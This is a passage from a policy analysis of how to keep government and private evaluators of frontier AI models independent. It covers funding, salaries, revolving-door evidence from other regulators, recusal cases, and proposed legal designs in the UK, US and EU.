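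The paper does not compare these projects with permanently funded evaluators, so it can't show how much better those do. It also defines independence to include the ability to continue testing over time, so temporary funding is almost certain to look bad. The practical argument for permanent funding is still sound, because an evaluator can't use a grant that ends this year to repeat its tests on next year's model. But permanent funding also gives an evaluator less reason to stay useful, because its money is guaranteed.

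By this standard, AISI's four-year settlement is much better than CAISSI's yearly appropriation. The American centre's loan is the most like project money of these. It can pay for computing now, but it is a poor basis for offering long-term jobs.

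## Who works for the evaluator

Secure long-term jobs would help an evaluator compete for staff, because few people can test advanced models and AI companies want to hire them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that AISI had more than 100 technical staff in January 2026. Among non-profit testers, METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, the American centre, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people.

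Many of the people who test AI models for governments used to work for the companies they now test, or will later. They already depend on politicians for their jobs, and may also depend on these companies for future work.

### Pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers and engineers, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, the ordinary civil service salary is only £74,605, and a "technical allowance" makes up nearly half the total. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base pay at AISI with pay elsewhere in Europe:

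| Role | EU AI Office | AISI | AI companies' European offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior technical | $52,000–109,000 | $126,000–175,000 | $241,000–422,000, sometimes over $724,000 |
| Policy | Slightly more than AISI | $49,000–74,000 (starting pay) | $199,000–290,000 |
| Legal | Slightly less than AISI | $58,000–101,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

The companies pay senior technical staff roughly twice as much as AISI does, and policy staff about four times as much. The policy figure probably exaggerates the gap because it compares starting salaries with a general range. The company figures come from salary-reporting websites and leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

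In December 2025 CAISI offered between $120,579 and $195,200 for a research scientist, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. If the cap is the top of CAISI's range, a new PhD often earns about $390,000 and a senior researcher at least $976,000.

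Public evaluators therefore have to attract people with something other than money. AISI offers early access to several companies' models and the chance to publish. The Star reported that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, used the same phrase in July when he told a House committee how the American centre should recruit. But people on a tour of duty expect to leave, and AI companies are the obvious next employers.

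Both governments have loosened their hiring rules. British civil service jobs normally require open competition, but the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. In 2024 the commission began letting AISI fill a small number of specialist jobs without open competition, provided candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors these appointments and publishes the senior ones. CAISI has hired under a "direct-hire authority", which lets it choose a qualified applicant without ranking the others.

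Nationality rules give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a larger pool of candidates than CAISI. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas CAISI's December advert required US citizenship, which excludes the many foreign researchers at American AI companies. AISI's advantage is smaller for secret work, because the highest British security clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence.

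AISI has still lost senior people. By November 2026, its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned in July that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur. However, none of these departures has a known link to the move to the Cabinet Office.

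### Whether future employers influence judgement

Patent examiners provide some of the strongest evidence that future employers can influence officials. They decide which inventions deserve a patent, and the law firms that represent inventors often hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than 10,000 examiners at the US patent office and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms, according to the patent attorneys Boult. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

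Other results make it less likely that examiners simply join firms whose work they already admire. The effect was weaker in recessions, when firms hired fewer examiners. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann write that examiners were also lenient towards other firms near their future employer. This makes sense if an examiner who hoped to live in a particular city tried to please all the likely employers there. The patents examiners granted to their future employers also received fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

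Credit-rating analysts behaved similarly. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers too generously compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. There was no sign that they did this for the other companies they covered.

Studies of financial regulators suggest the opposite. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, filed 789 notices in five years that they intended to represent companies before it, according to Chicago Booth. These notices don't show that anyone went easy on a company. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between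 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had pursued their cases harder than those who left for other careers. However, there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington who later joined such firms.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that banks reward leniency less well than the idea that strict rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable.

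Both financial studies have gaps. An ambitious lawyer may work hard on cases and also get a good job afterwards, without either causing the other. The SEC study also covers only cases that the agency brought, so it can't detect when a lawyer helped a future employer by not suing that employer's client.

The results probably differ because employers want different things. A law firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its client a patent, while a firm that defends companies in court wants lawyers who know how to win. AI companies have both kinds of interest. A tester who breaks through a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers pay for, and the developer can fix the weakness in private. But an official who decides whether to call a model dangerous in a public report can do the developer a favour by softening the report. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore be strictest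 for the people who set thresholds and approve reports.

Publication also affects testers' incentives. When AISI publishes a difficult test, any potential employer can see how good its staff are. If CAISI's results stay secret, the company that owns the model may be the only outsider that knows how good its testers are, which gives them more reason to please that company.

### Staff who depend on politicians

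Ministers can influence staff too. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (David Lewis, 2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, based on the White House ratings that Carrigan later used. The appointees' programmes got lower grades. Appointees had more education and more varied experience, but career managers knew their agencies better and stayed longer. The result is fairly credible because the White House had little reason to mark down its own appointees, although the lower grades may partly reflect presidents sending appointees to programmes already in trouble.

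Political influence can reach junior staff as well. CAISI warned applicants for a technical post that they might have to serve a one-year trial, after which they would lose their job without written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". The centre could consider their performance and whether keeping them would advance the goals of the agency or the government. A manager who disliked a tester's findings could therefore end the tester's employment by declining to sign the certification.

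Some remedies for low pay would increase this dependence. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of the AI Security and Innovation Act, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 experts outside the usual hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help the centre compete for staff, but the secretary would personally control the appointments and pay of its most valuable employees. AISI's exemptions from open competition carry a similar risk, since open competition helps stop ministers giving jobs to allies. There is no sign that ministers have done this at AISI, and the Civil Service Commission's monitoring provides some protection.

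### What the safeguards cost

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join a company they oversaw. British advisers who review former officials' new jobs consider how long each person has been out of government. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that the former prime minister had gone 14 months without access to official information. For Liam Booth-Smith, who had worked in Downing Street, the gap was just over 11 months, according to *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*. Most findings about a particular model go out of date within a year, but secret test questions may stay useful for longer.

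Researchers in a fast-moving field who have to wait a year lose income and fall behind, and the wait would most deter people who plan to return to industry. The government could pay them while they wait. If 20 of AISI's staff left each year and all earned the maximum £145,000, six months' pay for each would cost £1.45 million, or about 2.4% of AISI's £60 million budget. But the loss of up-to-date skills would probably deter recruits more than the loss of income.

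Selling shares in the companies under test (divestment) can cost far more. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) records that he sold his shares in it and three other AI companies at a price calculated as of June 2023, when he became chair. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened to those companies after he took office. He also agreed not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI.

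Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, according to The Star. At those valuations, an investor who sold £10,000 of shares at the start of 2023 gave up about £2.25 million, before allowing for dilution from new shares. Few employees could afford to give up that much. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists divestment rules among the reasons government can't compete with industry. An evaluator could instead let junior staff keep their shares if they disclose them and don't work on models from the companies they hold shares in. CAISI already requires technical recruits to file a confidential financial report within 30 days of joining and every year afterwards.

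Fixed terms let a specialist serve without giving up an industry career. CAISI could extend its technical appointments up to four years without a new competition. But if everyone serves exactly four years, a quarter of the staff are always in their last year, when a future employer's opinion matters most. Ten-year terms would reduce that to a tenth, but fewer people from industry would apply.

Protection from dismissal, by contrast, makes a job more attractive. But the evaluator may have to keep people whose skills are out of date, and AI skills go out of date quickly.

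Mixed teams combine people from industry with academics and intelligence officials, so that no finding depends on one person's career plans. This doesn't deter recruits, but each test needs more staff, which is harder for CAISI than for AISI. Evaluators could also record who worked on each test and have a colleague re-check a random sample, which would cost less. Auditors could then check whether people who later joined a developer had been easier on its models, as researchers did with patent examiners.

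### The chair of ARIA and the limits of recusal

Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, is the safeguard least likely to deter recruits because nobody has to sell shares or delay a new job. The British government relied on it in 2026 for Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. He had also helped create the taskforce that became AISI.

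Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford planned to join Anthropic. His new job was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed in August that he could remain chair of ARIA if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. ARIA was also a customer of the company, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, although both organisations said he had no part in their commercial discussions.

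The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether any conflict would be "too significant to be managed through recusal". Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

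In the reply of 18 September, McDonald did not say when recusal would be insufficient, but described stricter terms for Clifford's remaining weeks as chair, which were to end on 6 November. He had to step aside from any decision that could affect the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

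The Clifford case shows that recusal may not preserve public confidence, even when officials have reviewed the arrangement in advance. It isn't evidence that recusal fails to prevent bias, because nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. The stricter terms suggest that officials came to see the original ones as too narrow.

Recusal would work less well for the head of an AI evaluator. ARIA's chair could step aside from AI decisions and still have plenty to do, because much of the agency's work, such as its climate research, has little to do with Anthropic. At AISI, almost every important decision affects every developer. A chair employed by Anthropic could avoid discussing its models but would still influence how harshly the institute judged OpenAI's. Choosing which risks to test first could also help the company with the strongest safeguards against them.

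A junior tester is easier to recuse than a leader because a colleague can test the model instead, as long as enough colleagues have no conflict themselves. If a team of five includes three people who used to work for OpenAI, only two can test OpenAI's next model. An evaluator could therefore recuse testers who have a stake in one company from testing that company's models, but require its leaders to have no current job at, or financial interest in, any developer.

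## Proposed designs for an AI evaluation body

Rules on recusal and shareholdings protect an evaluator's findings from its own staff's conflicts of interest. Protecting the findings from ministers and companies depends on what the law makes the body responsible for, which department it belongs to, who can dismiss its head, how it gets access to models, what it has to publish and who oversees it. The table compares six arrangements on these points. Three are proposals, one from a Commons committee and two from bills by members of Congress. The other three already exist: the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, the EU AI Office, and the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let into their companies.

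| Design | Purpose | Parent | Protection of the head | Access | Publication | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee's plan for AISI | Supply evidence, while a separate regulator enforces | Cabinet Office at present | None listed | Developers must give evaluators meaningful access | Public entitled to know the evidence behind risk limits | Parliament, through ministers |
| NTSB | Find the causes of accidents and recommend remedies | None | Fixed terms and limits on dismissal, on paper | Can compel evidence | Must publish reports | Congress and its auditors |
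| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act and encourage the use of AI | European Commission | None | Can demand access and fine a refusal | List of highest-risk models, but no general duty to publish tests | EU courts and European Parliament |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Measure risks and support American leadership | NIST | None | Voluntary | Optional | Yearly report to two committees of Congress |
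| Great American AI Act draft | Test models and license private auditors | Commerce Department | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Developers must give licensed auditors access | Auditors report to the centre | Commerce secretary |
| Embedded assessors | Agreed with the company | Their own organisation | Up to their own organisation | Similar to an employee's, by agreement | Own reports, with company redactions | None required by law |

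### Keeping the evaluator apart from the regulator

The Commons business committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, would leave testing with AISI and create a new regulator by statute. The regulator could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Developers would have to reassess a system whenever its abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially. The committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

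The best argument for separating the tester from the regulator is that a regulator has a stake in its own earlier decisions. Europe's car authorities, for example, rarely found fault with vehicles they had approved. A separate tester can report that an approved model is dangerous without admitting a mistake. Developers may also speak more freely to a tester that can't punish them, although they would know that the regulator could act on its findings.

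The plan's main weakness is that it protects the regulator's powers better than the evaluator's judgement. None of the recommendations SCL lists would protect AISI's director, budget or reports. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk while still controlling the body that measures whether a model exceeds it. Euro countries were in a similar position when they forecast their own compliance with the deficit limit.

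The NTSB has stronger protections for its independence. It opened in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the FAA. Congress removed it from the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that the board might have to criticise other agencies and so had to be totally separate from them. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can compel evidence but can't make rules. The transport secretary must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The board also sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so legislators can see what the president has cut.

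The FAA did not always follow the board's advice, even after the board separated from the department. In 1972, before the separation, the board recommended changes to the DC-10 airliner after a cargo door blew open in flight. The FAA left the repairs to a voluntary programme run by the manufacturer, and in 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. After the separation, the FAA rejected the board's advice on smoke detectors before the ValuJet crash in 1996, though the board could then blame the FAA publicly.

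An AI evaluator would find it harder than the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to get people to take its warnings seriously. The NTSB usually speaks after a crash, when nobody doubts that something went wrong, whereas an AI evaluator warns of harm that may never happen. The duty to reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days would suit AI, though perhaps with a shorter deadline, because a developer may release another model within three months.

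### One body that tests and enforces

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also funds AI research and encourages businesses to adopt AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order its provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

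With these powers, the AI Office can get a model without relying on the developer's goodwill, and its findings can have consequences. A developer could still respond by launching its models late in Europe, or not at all. A bad result also creates work and conflict for the department that ordered the test, because officials who find a serious danger have to confront a company whose products their colleagues want Europeans to use. This gives officials a reason not to look for dangers, and a failure to look is harder to detect than a softened report.

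The AI Act has a partial safeguard against this. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. This lets a warning come from outside the department, but the Commission still decides whether to investigate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final law kept it in the Commission. EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, so the EU could move testing out of the Commission more easily than enforcement.

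The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for a single, independent statutory AI authority that would oversee companies, monitor harms, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, says the regulator should also set policy. An official would then make the decisions about acceptable risk that the business committee reserves for ministers.

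The government has not committed to either plan. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if it would help keep the public safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*. According to International Business Times UK, Prime Minister Burnham has proposed an international agreement that would let independent experts assess how companies manage risks, but so far he has only offered companies AISI's help.

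### Writing the American centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the American evaluator a basis in statute, which it now lacks, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members of Congress introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

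Transformer argues that a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and easier for the centre to recruit. The version of the bill published by the House Science Committee would also require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This might have helped in June, when the president's advisers fought over Anthropic's models and the testers had little say.

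The bill does much less to protect the centre's independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Developers could still refuse to share their models. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and would need a company's consent to make public any information it had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections encourage companies to share more. But the bill doesn't specify whether the results of testing a company's unreleased model count as information supplied by the company. If they do, the company could block their publication.

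The bill would also write into law the centre's two competing objectives, to measure the risks of AI and to support continued American leadership in it, with no rule on which comes first. The secretary would have to send Congress the centre's goals, priorities and measures of success each year, so legislators could see how the secretary ranked the two objectives. The section would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

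The secretary could choose to study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Those departments have competing objectives too. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the War Department wants to use their products, and the State Department has to maintain good relations with allies. NIST, by contrast, is a scientific agency with its own procedures for reviewing publications, which the bill requires the centre to follow where practicable. Moving the centre out of NIST could remove a layer of scientists between the testers and the politicians.

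The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would take the centre out of NIST, keep it in Commerce and greatly expand its role. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the centre would keep testing models and writing voluntary guidelines, and would also license private organisations to audit the largest developers. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the centre, within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

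Congress has passed none of this. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight committees, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting that bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

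### What American law can still protect

Congress could amend these bills to give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. It has long protected the heads of regulators this way, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Rebecca Slaughter, without accusing her of misconduct. The Supreme Court's decision in the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, weakened the protection. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect the decision to significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Even at the NTSB, where the law limits the grounds for dismissing board members, Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

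If a director only tests AI models and reports the results, Congress may still be able to protect them from being fired at will. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court recognised an exception that allows such protection for lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no power to make policy. A director appointed by the commerce secretary would fit that description better than a trade commissioner who can bring cases against companies. But it is unclear how the court would treat such a post after *Slaughter*, and the protection would be harder to defend if the director also licensed auditors, as the Great American AI Act draft proposes, because licensing would give the director more power.

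Some protections don't depend on who directs the centre. If the law required the centre to publish every evaluation within a set time, that duty would still apply after a president dismissed the director. Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal, and could ask for the centre's budget request directly, as it does with the NTSB.

The evaluator could also be placed in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. The president can't dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. A body controlled by Congress can't enforce the law, but an evaluator doesn't need to. However, the evaluator would depend on legislators for funding, and it might get less help from the intelligence agencies, which work for the president.

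### Private auditors under public supervision

A government can also leave most of the testing to private organisations and focus on supervising them. American bills call these independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines them as licensed, expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria, and describes several state laws from 2026. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. California will let qualified organisations earn an official designation but won't require developers to hire one. Connecticut will try out up to five of these organisations, and companies that pass can use the verification as evidence in civil cases.

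Private auditors can pay market salaries, and a president can't dismiss them. Several organisations could also test the same model in different ways, whereas a single public evaluator may repeat its own mistakes.

The main danger in the Great American AI Act draft is that a large developer, which would have to retain a licensed auditor, could apparently choose its own. Industrial plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors, who reported far too many pollution readings within the limit. The draft would let the centre revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods, but the centre would have to detect the problem first. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A small organisation could hardly afford to be liable for a catastrophe, but this immunity would also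 remove one reason for auditors to be careful.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would assign an accredited auditor to each company so that companies could not choose their own. But participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and have a separate administrator select the auditor.

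They also argue that the body that licenses auditors should not test models itself. The Great American AI Act draft instead gives both jobs to the centre. If a private auditor found a danger that the centre had missed, the centre would have a reason to question the auditor's work. But officials who never test models may not recognise a bad test. Letting the centre test models while another office makes licensing decisions would keep the expertise without the conflict of interest.

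In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar division. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. They also want AISI to help British testing companies grow, which they admit would require a political decision to widen its mandate. This added role would give AISI a reason to overlook poor work by the firms it had helped.

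Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They would rather see auditors examine how organisations use AI, for instance to screen job applicants. They criticise a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold would make everyone concerned lobby hard over a single finding.

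### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, announced places for six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

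Embedded assessors can see things that a test of a finished model would miss. They can talk to the engineers, follow a model through training and watch how a company uses its own AI to build the next version. If the self-improvement that AISI's directors warned about began, they would also be best placed to notice it early.

The companies have kept some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Redactions can be justified, for example to hide a working attack, but outside readers have to trust that the company removed only what it had to. Kalkar and colleagues write that disputes over publication have already begun to threaten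 the assessors' independence, and they worry that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, METR's staff work under a voluntary arrangement that the company can end. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop a company's AI system. They would start with what a company can publish on its own, then add a contract, and finally a law. They note that banking supervision also began with agreements among the banks and became binding later.

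Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going straight to legislation in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These powers would give the evaluators' findings more weight than any voluntary arrangement does. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Rules that a leading company helps to write may suit it better than its smaller rivals, which is a reason to have someone else draft the details.

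The public needs to know what assessors could not examine, whoever employs them. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement after each evaluation, giving its scope, overall result and limits. They would also let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence to judge. If a developer withheld information, the statement would then record the gap instead of giving the developer a clean report.

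### The case for staying inside government

Each of these designs moves some of the work away from ministers, but an evaluator inside government can more easily get the secret information needed to test models for biological weapons and cyberattack risks. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cyber agency to develop classified tests of new models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A private auditor could help with such work only if the government gave its staff security clearance.

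Official status also helps with access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and AISI published its findings six days later, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. When the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI in September, AISI regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. An evaluator without a minister's backing would have had nobody to negotiate on its behalf.

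The main weakness of this arrangement is that the minister can end the evaluator's independence. A government can reduce this risk without moving the evaluator. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is still part of the Department for Transport, but the law makes its investigations independent and requires it to publish its final reports. Its chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary, not to the officials responsible for aviation policy. AISI could stay in the Cabinet Office on similar terms, with a legal duty to publish its results after a limited delay. However, AISI would lack the branch's advantage that crashes are public, which makes it hard for a minister to pretend there was nothing to investigate.

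### Who would check an independent evaluator

An evaluator that nobody can overrule may still be careless, biased or out of date, and no single overseer could catch all of these faults. A parliamentary committee can ask why the evaluator spent a year on one risk, and an audit office can check whether it followed its own published rules, but neither is likely to know whether its tests were sound.

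Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body supervising private auditors re-examine some evaluations chosen at random, along with some that were high-stakes or drew credible complaints. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board already reviews parts of company audits to check their quality. Similar reviews could work for a public evaluator if the reviewers came from outside its parent department. Companies should also be able to dispute a finding before another group of experts, with any unresolved disagreement left on the record. This would let a developer correct a real mistake but not suppress the report.

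Forensic laboratories use another method that would suit AI. They test their staff with samples whose correct answers the organisers already know, sometimes hidden among ordinary work. Reviewers could similarly give an evaluator some models with a planted flaw and some without, then count the flaws it missed and the false alarms it raised. They would need many models for a precise estimate. If an evaluator found 15 of 20 planted flaws, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 51% and 91%. If it found 150 of 200, the range would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

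Foreign evaluators would make good reviewers, since they have the skills and answer to a different government. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the American centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in adversary countries. The centre and Britain's AISI could then repeat some of each other's tests. This would work for models already on sale, but the White House would have to let British testers see unreleased ones in time.
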